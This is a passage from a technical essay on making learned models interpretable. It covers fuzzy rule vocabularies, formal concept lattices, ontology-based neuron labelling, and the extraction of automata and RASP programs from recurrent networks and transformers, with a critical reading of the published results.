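*D* = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²).

On nine datasets, ordinary ANFIS models with five rules had an average *D* of 0.08 to 0.16. Five evenly spaced centres would be 0.25 apart, so the trained sets were bunched together, and it would be hard to find five different words for them.

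Their own version, X-ANFIS, adds a third step to each round of training, which moves the centres of neighbouring sets until *D* is close to 0.5. *D* reached 0.50 on all nine datasets. They measure accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. It changed by no more than 0.03 on eight datasets, but fell from 0.56 to 0.43 on the ninth, which concerns the noise of aircraft wings.

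I would not read a *D* of 0.50 as proof that the sets have become nameable, though.

The measure also counts differences in width. If the five centres lie between 0 and 1, neighbouring centres are at most 0.25 apart on average, so neighbouring widths must differ by at least 0.25 on average to reach 0.50. A narrow set inside a wide one with the same centre can score 0.5, even though it would make no sense to label one "low" and the other "medium".

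### Conditions for a readable vocabulary

Researchers have long tried to prevent such drift by restricting the sets. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) lists the usual conditions:

- there are only as many terms as one can justify;
- the sets are different enough to stand for different concepts;
- every set has at least one value with degree 1;
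- neighbouring sets overlap;
- every possible value belongs to some set to a significant degree.

Triangular sets whose degrees add up to 1 at every value, like those for temperature above, satisfy most of this list automatically. Any value then belongs to at most two terms, and the centres alone determine the vocabulary.

For fuzzy rules to be read as sentences, a word must also have the same meaning in every rule. ANFIS models often violate this condition because each rule has its own fuzzy sets. The conditions can also conflict. With 50 rules, Khaled and colleagues could keep the sets distinct only by leaving gaps in the coverage or giving up a coherent vocabulary.

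Some programs build the conditions into the search. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) adjusts its sets to separate the classes, but keeps "low" below "medium" and "medium" below "high", and guarantees full coverage. This rules out the worst results, but the conditions only concern how the sets relate to each other, not whether a set matches what people mean by the word. Triangular temperature sets centred on 100, 112 and 140 °C are in the right order, cover the whole range and their memberships add up to 1, but "medium" is still wrong for a dyer who means 120 °C.

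The more reliable method is to have people define the sets and keep them fixed during training. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) do this in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* to predict how much water passes through a membrane. They gave each of three inputs the terms low, medium and high, evenly spaced and shared by all rules. This allows 3³ = 27 rules, and they removed the 12 that hardly ever fired. Training changed only the rules' conclusions. They write that adjusting the sets might reduce the error further but could shift them away from their meaning.

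The model with fixed words had an average error of 7.0%, compared with 8.2% for a model whose sets came from clustering the data. Each figure is the best of about 100 runs, so the difference may not mean much, but using fixed words clearly didn't badly hurt accuracy.

Khaled and colleagues also count 15 rules against 18 in favour of the fixed words. The printed rules suggest a different comparison. To the precision shown, the clustering model's 18 rules contain only four different ones, repeated up to eight times. It is the shorter model, but its sets are hard to name. Two of its four sets for the pressure difference have the same width and are centred on 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation. The model with fixed words is longer, and all its conditions are readable. Its conclusions are still formulas, such as

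flux = 0.15 × molecular weight + 0.56 × pressure difference − 0.15 × velocity + 0.22.

### Hüllermeier's objection

Hüllermeier thinks that fuzzy models learned from data are no more interpretable than other models, and often less. He accepts that an expert can understand a small model she wrote herself. But when a program learns the model and she only uses it, he sees no reason to assume that the rules are close to what she has in mind.

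Part of Hüllermeier's argument is about the number of rules. If a model has *n* terms for each of *m* inputs, the complete grid contains *n*<sup>*m*</sup> rules, so five terms for each of ten inputs give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. A learner doesn't have to keep them all, as the desalination model shows, and some methods start from clusters rather than a grid. But according to Hüllermeier, the number of rules still grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs, because each rule covers only a small box of possible inputs.

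Splitting the problem would reduce the number of rules. If a function *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) can be written as *g*(*x*, *h*(*y*, *z*)), two rule bases with 25 rules each can replace one with 125. A chain of nine such rule bases would handle ten inputs with 225 rules. However, someone must then explain what each intermediate quantity means, and Hüllermeier warns that such hierarchies may be even harder to interpret. He prefers fuzzy pattern trees, which combine conditions step by step with simple operators.

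He also argues that a learned set may have no suitable word, and that different users may not agree on one, because the set depends on a random sample, outliers can distort it, and the program tunes it for accuracy. This makes the model hard to present, since showing the membership functions overloads the reader with technical detail, while showing only words assumes that the words fit.

The bunched sets in ordinary ANFIS support this second argument. *HyperANFIS* (2026) offers weaker support. On a breast cancer dataset, one rule of an ordinary ANFIS model dominated in 43% of the validation cases, and the next most common dominated in only 10.5%. The paper counts this as a loss of interpretability, but a decision that rests on one rule is surely easier to read than an average of several. Hüllermeier gives no measurements and concedes that interpretability is hard to measure objectively. He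 also points out that large decision trees have the same problem of size.

### Adding words to FURIA

FURIA, a program designed by Hühn and Hüllermeier, starts from ordinary rules with sharp boundaries and softens them. The rule "if *A* is at most 5, the class is positive" might become a rule that applies fully up to 5, then less and less until it stops applying at 8. To find the 8, the program tries the training values above 5 and keeps the one that gives the purest rule. Hühn and Hüllermeier thought that this softening did not make the rules harder to read, and for a single rule that seems right.

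But each rule has its own boundaries. Another rule might fade out between 4 and 4.5, so "low" has no common meaning across rules. FURIA also adds up the support from all the rules for a class before predicting. *QCBA* (2017), which presents a competing method, finds FURIA the most accurate program in its comparison but remarks that fuzzy rules can sacrifice explainability for accuracy.

In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanation of Fuzzy Information Granules* (2021), Stepin, Catalá Bolós and colleagues add a linguistic layer on top of FURIA that translates the sets in the rules into a vocabulary shared across the whole model. The program can then explain why it chose one class and why it didn't choose the others. They tried it on beer styles and types of vehicle and report accuracy comparable to a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. A later paper by the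 same group, *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* (2022), illustrates the translation. A rule that reads "Color IS MF0", where MF0 is just the first membership function, might become "Color IS Pale".

The vocabulary term that best matches a fuzzy rule can still be wrong for some inputs. Suppose *A* runs from 0 to 10, and consider the rule that is fully valid up to 5 and fades out at 8. In the shared vocabulary, "low" is fully true up to 3 and false from 5, while "medium" rises from 3 to a peak at 5 and falls to 0 at 7. One common measure of similarity divides the area two sets share by the area they cover together. "Low" scores 0.62, the best of any single term. But at *A* = 6 the rule fires at 0.67, while "low" has a degree of 0, so the explanation "because *A* is low" would be false by the vocabulary's definition. "Low or medium" scores 0.92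 and has a degree of 0.5 at that point, so a longer phrase can remove most of the mismatch.

The layer therefore only partly addresses Hüllermeier's complaint about missing words. It supplies the words, but the sentence now stands in for the rule, and somebody has to check how well it fits. Stepin and colleagues (2022) warn that explanations in words may be underinformative or even misleading, and Stepin, Suffian and colleagues (2024) add that terms without a grounded meaning can undermine a fuzzy system's explainability.

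The layer doesn't address how rules interact. The method in the 2022 paper explains a decision with the single strongest rule for the chosen class. Suppose two FURIA rules each give class B a support of 0.3 and one rule gives class A 0.5. FURIA adds the supports for each class and chooses B, because its total of 0.6 is more than 0.5. A reader who sees only one of the rules for B wouldn't learn that it would have lost to the rule for A on its own.

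*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) takes the vocabulary from the person who will receive the explanation. Its program looks for changes to a case that would alter the model's output, and favours changes that this person's words can express. If a bank clerk counts both €3,000 and €3,200 fully as "savings", a change from one to the other explains nothing to that clerk. Using each person's own vocabulary deals with disagreement between users about words. However, each explanation covers only what would have to change in one case, and the model's own rules may remain unreadable.

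### Nineteen rules for sewer pipes

Another way to avoid the labelling problem is to use words that a profession has already defined. Le, Ma and Straccia (2026) do this in *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks*. Their system uses a single image to rate a pipe's condition from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most severe. A neural network scores the image for 14 standard inspection codes, such as "deformation" or "roots in pipeline". Then 19 rules extracted from a decision tree turn the scores into a rating.

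The program treats the network's score as the degree to which a code is present, and 1 minus the score as the degree to which it is absent. In one version, it multiplies the degrees of a rule's conditions by each other and by the rule's confidence, which is the share of training cases covered by the rule that had the rating it predicts. It then combines the support for each rating and chooses the rating with the most support.

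This version rated 74.8% of the 326 test images correctly, compared with 63.5% for a network that rated images directly. But 209 of the images have a rating of 1, so a program that always answered 1 would score 64.1%, slightly more than that network. The numbers of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages, show where the improvement came from.

| True rating | Test images | Network alone | Network and rules | Rules with the true codes |
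|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 151 | 196 | 208 |
| 2 | 53 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 47 | 20 | 17 | 34 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 326 | 207 | 244 | 281 |

The system correctly rated 45 more images with a rating of 1 and two more with a rating of 5, but ten fewer with ratings in between. It recognised one of the 13 pipes with a rating of 4 and rated six of them as 1, which could be a costly mistake for a city that uses the ratings to plan repairs. The rules reached 86.2% accuracy when given the true codes instead of the network's scores, so many of the errors come from the network. The ratings used as labels are averages of scores that five language models gave after reading the inspectors' notes. The accuracy therefore measures agreement with those models, and Le and colleagues suggest that experts check the labels.

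The vocabulary is sound, and some of the rules are very easy to read, such as the one that gives a rating of 5 whenever there is a break or collapse. Another gives a rating of 1 if twelve codes are all absent. This is tedious to read as a sentence, but in the original tree it is just what remains after the other questions have been answered no. The fuzzy degrees matter little here. When Le and colleagues rounded the scores to yes or no at 0.5 on their validation images, their main measure for choosing between versions fell only from 0.531 to 0.528.

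Odd rules are also easier to notice when the rules are readable. A pipe with roots and none of five other codes is rated 4 if the code "inspection abandoned" is present and 3 if it is absent. That code records what the inspectors did, so an engineer may well ask whether it belongs in a rule about damage. For one of the misrated pipes, the network gave this code a score of only 0.003, so the system rated the pipe 3 instead of 4. An engineer can use the rules to trace the mistake to that score.

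## How can learned concepts be ordered from general to specific?

The 14 inspection codes in the sewer system form a flat list. An engineer might see a break and a collapse as two kinds of structural damage, but the 19 rules don't record this, so nobody can read them at a coarser level. If concepts are ordered from general to specific, a reader can start with a few broad ones and look at the details only where they matter.

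### Granules inside granules

Zeng and Zhong (2008), in *On Granular Knowledge Structures*, start from a table of cases and attributes. A formula such as "savings = yes" picks out some of the cases. They call the pair

(φ, *m*(φ))

a concept granule, where φ is the formula and *m*(φ) is the set of cases that satisfy it. In the terms used earlier, φ is the concept's intension and *m*(φ) is its extension. One granule is a sub-concept of another if its extension lies inside the other's. In the loan table, "steady income and savings" covers two kinds of applicant and is a sub-concept of "steady income", which covers four.

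Zeng and Zhong apply this to papers from two conferences on rough sets, which cover nine theories and five areas of application. Zooming in replaces a granule with the granules one level below it, so "theory" becomes the nine theories. Zooming out does the reverse. A reader can zoom out from "data reduction in bioinformatics" to all papers on data reduction or to all papers on bioinformatics, depending on the view they have chosen. Readers can also subtract one structure from another, which in one example leaves two topics that appear in only one of the two structures. Zeng and Zhong argue from these examples that the structures help people understand a body of knowledge, but they don't test this on readers.

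The ordering also sometimes fails to separate a general concept from a more specific one. Of the seven papers in the printed table, only one is about medical science, and its theory is "logics and reasoning". The formulas "medical science" and "medical science, using logics and reasoning" therefore have the same extension, and each granule counts as a sub-concept of the other.

### Twelve concepts in the loan table

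Formal concept analysis, a theory that Bernhard Ganter and Rudolf Wille developed, removes this ambiguity by keeping only the longest description of each set of cases. It uses two operations, both written with a prime:

- for a set of attributes *B*, *B*′ is the set of cases that have all of them;
- for a set of cases *A*, *A*′ is the set of attributes that all of them share.

A formal concept is a pair (*A*, *B*) with *A*′ = *B* and *B*′ = *A*. Neither set can grow without shrinking the other.

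Applying both operations to a set of attributes *B* gives its closure, *B*″. In the loan table with four columns, the three inputs and "approved", let *B* be steady income and savings. Two kinds of applicant have both attributes, and the neuron approves them. The closure is therefore steady income, savings and approved, and closing this set again adds nothing.

Four columns allow 2⁴ = 16 sets of attributes. Twelve of them are already closed, so the table has twelve concepts.

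| Attributes in the concept | Kinds of applicant it covers | Number of such concepts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 1 |
| one input | 4 | 3 |
| approved | 4 | 1 |
| one input, approved | 3 | 3 |
| two inputs, approved | 2 | 3 |
| all three inputs, approved | 1 | 1 |

The twelve concepts, ordered by their extensions, form a concept lattice with the concept that covers everyone at the top. The four sets that are not closed contain at least two inputs but not "approved", which the closure adds. Each addition gives an implication that holds throughout the table, such as "steady income and savings, therefore approved". The three implications with two inputs match the three conjunctions that extraction programs found for this neuron, and the implication with all three inputs follows from them.

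The table yields no useful implications about refusals, because it marks only what an applicant has. Getting "no income and no savings, therefore refused" would require extra columns for the missing attributes and for refusal. An implication also holds only for the cases in the table. Suppose an auditor's table included nobody with savings and a clean record but no steady income. All the approved applicants in it would then have a steady income, so the lattice would contain the implication "approved, therefore steady income", which is false of the neuron.

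Lattices can also become enormous. As Schmitt (2026) notes in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, a table can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> concepts, where *n* is the number of cases or the number of attributes, whichever is smaller. A table reaches this limit if it has as many applicants as attributes and each applicant lacks exactly one attribute, a different one each time. With 30 applicants and 30 attributes, such a table has 900 cells and more than a billion concepts. The lattices of less contrived tables also grow quickly. The lattice for the bank that asks eleven questions and requires six yes answers has 3,072 concepts, although one M-of-N rule describes the bank's decisions completely.

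### From weights to logic trees

The loan lattice describes the neuron's decisions. Schmitt applies formal concept analysis to a network's weights instead, which requires a specially designed network. For two attributes, it has four inputs, one for each combination of yes and no. Suppose the attributes are steady income and savings (the numbers below are Schmitt's, but the loan is not). An applicant who has a steady income to degree 0.8 and savings to degree 0.1 gives the inputs

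- neither: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- savings only: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- income only: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- both: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The network has one layer of ReLU units. Like the exact trees, it reduces to a linear formula once we know which units are on, with one weight for each combination. For one pattern of units, the weights are −8, 3, 6 and 2, and the applicant scores 3.1, above the threshold of 2.

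Formal concept analysis needs a table of yes/no entries, so the program rescales the weights, rounds them down to 0, 3, 3 and 2, and writes these numbers in binary.

| | Neither | Savings only | Income only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twos | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each pattern of units has its own table of this kind. Stacked together, the tables form a three-dimensional array, which Schmitt calls a bit tensor. The program looks for blocks filled with 1s, which are the concepts of this three-way table. It takes out the block that contributes most to the weights and repeats the search on what is left. In the example, it first takes the two middle columns, worth 2 + 1 = 3, and then the remaining 1 under "both", worth 2. The score is now

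3 × (exactly one of income and savings) + 2 × (both).

The program turns each part into a small decision tree, which Schmitt calls a logic tree.

The reading is not unique, because two blocks tie for first place. Starting with the row of twos would give

2 × (at least one of income and savings) + 1 × (exactly one).

This formula always gives the same score, but a reader might come away with a different idea of what the network rewards.

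Rounding also brings the applicant close to refusal, with a new score of 2.38 against an adjusted threshold of 2.36. Each additional bit halves the largest possible rounding error in a weight, so a few more bits mostly solve this problem.

Schmitt tested the method on one dataset of 356 people, half of whom donated blood. The network used four attributes, such as the number of months since a person's last donation, so it had 16 inputs. It had five ReLU units and was 74% accurate, apparently on the same people it was trained on. With seven bits per weight, the extracted concepts also reached 74%. Schmitt then picked four concepts that together cover 305 of the people and are each at least 70% accurate on the people they cover.

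One of the four is very easy to read. It describes people who donated recently and often, have given a lot of blood in total and started not long ago. Everyone it picked out was a donor, but it found only 9% of the donors among the 180 people it covers. These figures imply that about 59 of the 180 were donors, so answering "no" for everybody would be right about 67% of the time, which is close to the 70%. Another of the four predicts a donation for nearly all of the 33 people it covers. Its tree has six paths, and Schmitt calls it hard to interpret.

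Scale is the main obstacle. Every additional attribute doubles the number of inputs, so a network with 20 attributes would need more than a million. The method also can't explain an ordinary network already in use, because a network has to be trained on these attribute combinations from the start.

### Using a lattice to train a network

A standard concept bottleneck model predicts all its concepts in one layer, just before the answer. Image networks tend to respond to general properties such as texture in their early layers and to more specific ones later. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026), Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues use a lattice to match the concepts to this progression.

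One method orders concepts from general to specific in a lattice, which it builds from a table of classes and their attributes. The concept "animal, vertebrate" might cover dogs, cats and tigers, while the more specific "animal, vertebrate, feline" covers only cats and tigers. To match each level of the lattice to a depth in the network, the method groups the network's activations at several depths into clusters and counts how many classes each cluster mixes. If the clusters at some depth mix eight classes on average, a level whose concepts cover about eight classes fits there.

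At each chosen layer, the network has to predict that level's attributes and the group of classes that are still possible. It multiplies later class scores by earlier ones, so a class with a low early score rarely gets a high score later. The main models have two such layers.

Vemuri and colleagues compared their model with ten earlier concept-based models on three image datasets. They also tried a simpler version that stacks the attribute layers at the end of the network.

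| Dataset | Standard concept bottleneck | Best of the ten earlier models | Lattice levels at different depths | Lattice levels stacked at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 90.4% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR100 | 76.6% | 79.1% | 79.5% | 82.4% |

The lattice model was more accurate than a standard concept bottleneck on all three datasets. Spreading the levels over the network raised accuracy on two of them but lowered it by about three points on CIFAR100. The activations also formed purer clusters than in the earlier models, as expected, since training directly rewards the middle layers for separating groups of classes. The purer clusters don't show that people can read those layers more easily.

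Ordering concepts from general to specific helps people correct a model's mistakes. If the model mistakes a dog for an elephant, a general attribute is probably wrong, whereas confusing a dog with a cat suggests an error in a specific one. On ImageNet100, correcting the model at the level where the true class had dropped out fixed more mistakes than correcting it at the last layer.

The order may not have to come from formal concept analysis. When Vemuri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a two-level hierarchy, accuracy stayed within one percentage point on every dataset. They prefer the lattice because of a test for leakage, in which they switched off 1% of the attributes at random. On ImageNet100, the lattice model's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 60.6%, and the GPT-4 version's from 91.5% to 89.2%. They conclude that the GPT-4 version must be getting information from somewhere other than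 the named attributes. That may be right, but a model can also stay accurate after losing a few attributes because the remaining ones carry the same information. The lattice model's 31-point drop after such a small change would also concern people who rely on it.

The size of a lattice depends heavily on the share of cells marked in its table. The AwA2 table, with 50 classes and 85 attributes, has about 37% of its cells marked, and its lattice has 64,315 concepts on 26 levels. The ImageNet100 table is larger, with 100 classes and 700 attributes, but less than 3% of its cells are marked, and its lattice has only 1,593 concepts. Computing the AwA2 lattice took only 37 seconds, but 64,315 concepts are too many for anyone to read.

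Like the knowledge landmarks, these lattices describe what the network is supposed to learn, so any mistake in the table becomes part of the training. A language model supplied the attributes for ImageNet100 and CIFAR100. It listed both "fish" and "mammal" for the electric ray, so the lattice groups the ray with mammals as well as fish.

### Describing a neuron with an ontology

Formal concept analysis derives the order from a table, whereas people usually write the order in an ontology themselves. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines classes and how they relate, for example that every armchair is a chair. A knowledge graph records individual things and links them by named relations, as in "image 1556 contains a door". If a knowledge graph uses an ontology's vocabulary, a program can conclude that an image containing an armchair also contains a chair.

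Classes can be combined into class expressions. "Images that contain a door but no bed" is written

Image ⊓ ∃contains.Door ⊓ ¬∃contains.Bed.

Ontologies can also supply the terms for surrogate decision trees, but class expressions can describe single neurons. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) label neurons this way, first generating each label as a hypothesis and then checking it.

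Concept induction supplies the hypothesis. The program receives a set *P* of images that activate the neuron, a set *N* of images that don't, and the background knowledge. It searches for a class expression that is true of every image in *P* and of none in *N*. Often no expression does this, so the program looks for one that classifies the most images correctly. If "contains a door" is true of eight out of ten images in *P* and one out of ten in *N*, it classifies 8 + 9 = 17 of the 20 correctly, or 85%.

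*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. The researchers analysed a layer of 64 neurons near the output, using 1,370 images and a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. Because the classes form a hierarchy, the program can propose a more general label, such as "furniture" for a neuron that responds to chairs, tables and sofas, even if no annotator used that word.

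Although the vocabulary has two million classes, the photographs connect to it only through the objects that annotators marked in them. For a neuron that responds to dim light, the program can't produce the label "dim light", but it may produce "lamp" if lamps are common in dim rooms. Dalal and colleagues chose a layer near the output because earlier layers respond to lines, textures and colours, which a vocabulary of objects doesn't describe well.

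### Testing the labels

A label that fits the images used to find it may not fit others. In the scene experiments, the researchers therefore retrieved new images for each label and checked whether those images activated the neuron. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) instead set aside 30% of their images for the test.

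The 2026 study covers networks that identify plants, weeds and plant diseases. Earlier work had shown that such networks can often classify a 20-by-20-pixel patch that contains little or no plant. On one dataset with two classes, they classified 91% of the patches correctly, although such results are partly due to some classes being more common than others. The 2026 study examines which properties of the patches activate the networks' neurons.

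The vocabulary consists of measurements of texture, edges and shape. The program divides each measurement into ranges and makes each range a class in the knowledge graph. For each neuron, images that produce at least 80% of its highest activation are positive examples. Images that produce some activation, but no more than 20% of the highest, are negative examples. The program leaves out the images in between when it searches for a label, but the test includes them.

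To pass, a label has to meet two conditions on the held-out images. Images that fit the label must activate the neuron more than the others do, with *p* < 0.05, and the difference must be large enough. Dalal and colleagues measure its size by Cliff's delta. Take every pair made up of one image that fits and one that doesn't. Then

δ = (share of pairs where the fitting image activates the neuron more) − (share where it activates it less).

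They require a δ of at least 0.33, so up to about a third of the pairs can go the wrong way.

They started with 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. The program found an expression for 77,027 of them, and 48,013 were specific enough and had enough images to test. Of these, 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of the original combinations. If all the labels were worthless, at most about 5% of those tested, or 2,400, should pass by luck, so most of the 13,164 probably reflect something real. These labels belong to fewer than 13,164 neurons, since one neuron can pass with labels from several families. A polysemantic neuron can also pass with a label for just one of its concepts.

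### What the vocabulary leaves out

The labels' pass rate depended heavily on the words available. Labels based on edges passed in 64.5% of tests, while labels based on one kind of brightness histogram passed in only 4.5%. For one family of shape measurements, the program labeled every neuron "Thing", the class that contains everything. The program found no useful way to tell the images apart using those measurements, but the neurons may still have responded to shape.

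Labels also passed less often in the deepest layers, averaging 12.0% of tests compared with 40.2% in the middle layers. The choice of vocabulary could explain some of this difference, because Dalal and colleagues asked a language model which measurements to try at each depth, and they tested edges only in the middle layers. But the rate also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%, for one family of texture measurements tested at all three depths. The deep neurons may well respond to objects or parts of plants, which this vocabulary has no words for. The scene experiments had the opposite limitation, with words for objects but none for texture.

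A logical expression can still be hard to read. One class in the knowledge graph, for example, covers values of a particular texture filter from 0.105 to 0.150. A programmer can check whether an image falls in that range, but a farmer would learn very little from it.

The labels also don't show how much a network relies on the background. Only 19.2% of them passed in the cassava dataset, where the networks relied on it strongly, compared with 40.5% in the sugarcane dataset, where they relied on it less. Even a label that passes shows only that a property and a neuron's activation occur together, not that the activation affects the network's behaviour. Dalal and colleagues didn't test for such effects, but they suggest altering or removing background properties in future work to see whether the predictions change.

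## When is an automaton, a program or an equation the better form?

Rules, lattices and neuron labels describe a case by the conditions it meets. These descriptions work badly when the answer depends on a sequence of steps, a repeated procedure, or quantities that vary smoothly.

Suppose an application form has ten yes/no questions, and a network accepts the form if the number of yes answers is odd. This is the parity problem. A conjunction that leaves out even one question must be wrong for some forms, because changing any answer changes the decision. So each of the 512 acceptable forms needs its own conjunction of ten conditions. A rule that counts yes answers is shorter ("exactly 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 yes answers"), but its list of counts still grows with the number of questions.

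A finite automaton needs only two states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves to a new state after each symbol, and accepts the sequence if the last state is an accepting state.

| State | After a yes | After a no | Accept if the form ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | odd | even | no |
| odd | even | odd | yes |

The same two states work for ten questions or ten thousand.

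An equation can state a physical law much more briefly than rules can. For example, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, which an equation expresses in one short line using 1/*r*². Stating the force to within 10% for distances from 1 to 100 would take 46 rules such as "if the distance is between 1 and 1.1, the force is 0.9", even with both masses fixed.

### Learning an automaton from questions

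Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the teacher accepts a particular string. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used trained recurrent networks as the teacher. Like an automaton, a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time, but its state is a list of perhaps hundreds of decimal numbers.

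*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates L* with strings that contain an even number of a's and an even number of b's. One possible run goes like this:

1. The teacher accepts the empty string and rejects "a" and "b". It also accepts "aa" and rejects "ab".
2. The program proposes an automaton with two states, one for accepted strings and one for rejected strings. It treats "a" and "b" as the same state.
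3. The teacher returns the counterexample "bb", which it accepts and the automaton rejects. Adding a "b" to "a" gives a rejected string, but adding a "b" to "b" gives an accepted one, so they must be different states.
4. The new automaton has three states and wrongly accepts "aba". This counterexample separates "a" from "ab" and adds a fourth state.

The program keeps the answers in a table:

| String so far | Accept now? | Accept after adding "b"? | Accept after adding "a"? |
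|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| a | no | no | yes |
| b | no | yes | no |
| ab | no | no | no |

The four rows are all different, so the automaton needs at least four states, and here four are enough. In general, two strings belong to the same state exactly when every continuation gives the same result for both. According to *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the automaton's size and the total length of the counterexamples.

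Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls them almost always infeasible in practice and describes random sampling as a substitute. If an automaton agrees with the network on 300 random strings, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of strings drawn in the same way. But the important disagreements may be in strings that random sampling almost never produces.

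Weiss and colleagues therefore search for counterexamples inside the network. Their program divides the network's possible states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. It starts with a single region. Whenever the rough automaton and the one from L* conflict, the program runs the network on the strings concerned. If the L* automaton is wrong, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the program splits one. The search ends when the two automata agree, although this doesn't prove that either matches the network.

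### What Weiss and colleagues recovered

They first tested the method on the Tomita languages, seven standard sets of strings of 0s and 1s. The fifth is the example above, with 0 and 1 in place of a and b. The program recovered all seven from trained networks in under two seconds each. In 54 more experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. An older method, which divides the range of every number in the network's state into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

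The next test was balanced parentheses mixed with letters. No finite automaton can recognise all such strings, because each extra level of nesting needs another state. The program produced automata for increasingly deep nesting, up to eight levels, and they matched the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When random sampling replaced the internal search, L* produced automata for only two or three levels. The internal search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

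The method failed to produce a usable description of a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The last automaton it built before time ran out had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. But the method was still a good way to find the network's mistakes. The network had scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet within seconds the method found that it wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem".

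When extraction works, we can check claims about strings of every length. Suppose we want to know whether an automaton ever accepts an address without an "@". A program can pair each of the automaton's states with a record of whether an "@" has occurred, then look for a path to an accepting state on which none has. For 134 states, this gives at most 268 combinations. This proves the result for the automaton, but it applies to the network only if the two match. A reader who knows what the symbols mean and how to follow arrows can easily read an automaton with four states, but can't read one with 134 by eye.

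### Automata from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to combine information from many positions at once instead of updating a single state after every symbol. The internal search that Weiss and colleagues use therefore doesn't carry over directly, although membership queries still work.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) reports that when a transformer had learned a language well, the automaton extracted from it usually agreed with it completely. Agreement was around 90% when the transformer had learned the language imperfectly. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) found a flaw in how researchers train and test such models. The fourth Tomita language, for example, forbids "000", so its automaton needs a state that it enters after "000" and from which it never accepts. Transformers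 trained only on valid strings didn't learn such states. The usual accuracy measure can still give a perfect score to a transformer that has learned the wrong language.

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) extends extraction to nested structures. It points out that earlier grammars for nested strings described a network only on inputs whose brackets match. Such a grammar couldn't have revealed the unbalanced string that Weiss and colleagues found. The new method works on transformers and learns an automaton that covers all trees over the chosen symbols.

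Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, approach the problem theoretically. In a weighted automaton, every arrow carries a number. Multiplying the numbers along a path gives the path's weight, and a string's value is the sum over all its paths. Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent calculation that updates the attention average one token at a time. (Their printed formula divides by the total weight twice, but leaving out the last division fixes this.) They then build a table with the entries

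*H*[*p*, *s*] = *f*(*ps*),

where *f*(*ps*) is the network's output for the beginning *p* followed by the ending *s*. The rank of the complete table, which is how many independent rows it has, equals the number of states that an exact weighted automaton needs.

The complete table is infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues approximate it by limiting the length of *p* and *s*. The table's size grows exponentially with this limit. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of two tokens, it already has about 2.5 billion rows. The automaton's states come from a matrix decomposition, so they may not mean anything to a reader. Such an automaton would mainly be useful for verification. Agarwal and colleagues also give a statistical test for whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a given weighted automaton, which requires only samples from the model.

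### From sixteen million lines to three

A program may suit a transformer better than an automaton would. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. "Select" scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and "aggregate" uses those scores to average information from those positions. Other operations transform the values at each position separately.

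Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small trained transformers into a version of the RASP language. The first translation has lines for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. This translation is exact if each layer's normalisation, a step that rescales the activations, can be replaced by a linear formula. They then remove lines that have little effect on the output and replace tables of numbers with standard operations where possible. They count the resulting program as a success if it matches the network's output on at least 90% of inputs.

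For a transformer with four layers that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation had 16,201,616 lines. Most of them come from splitting the operations at each position into parts with a single input. Without this splitting, the formula in the paper gives about 332,000 lines. The final program has three:

1. Average the characters, which gives the share of each.
2. Use the shares as scores.
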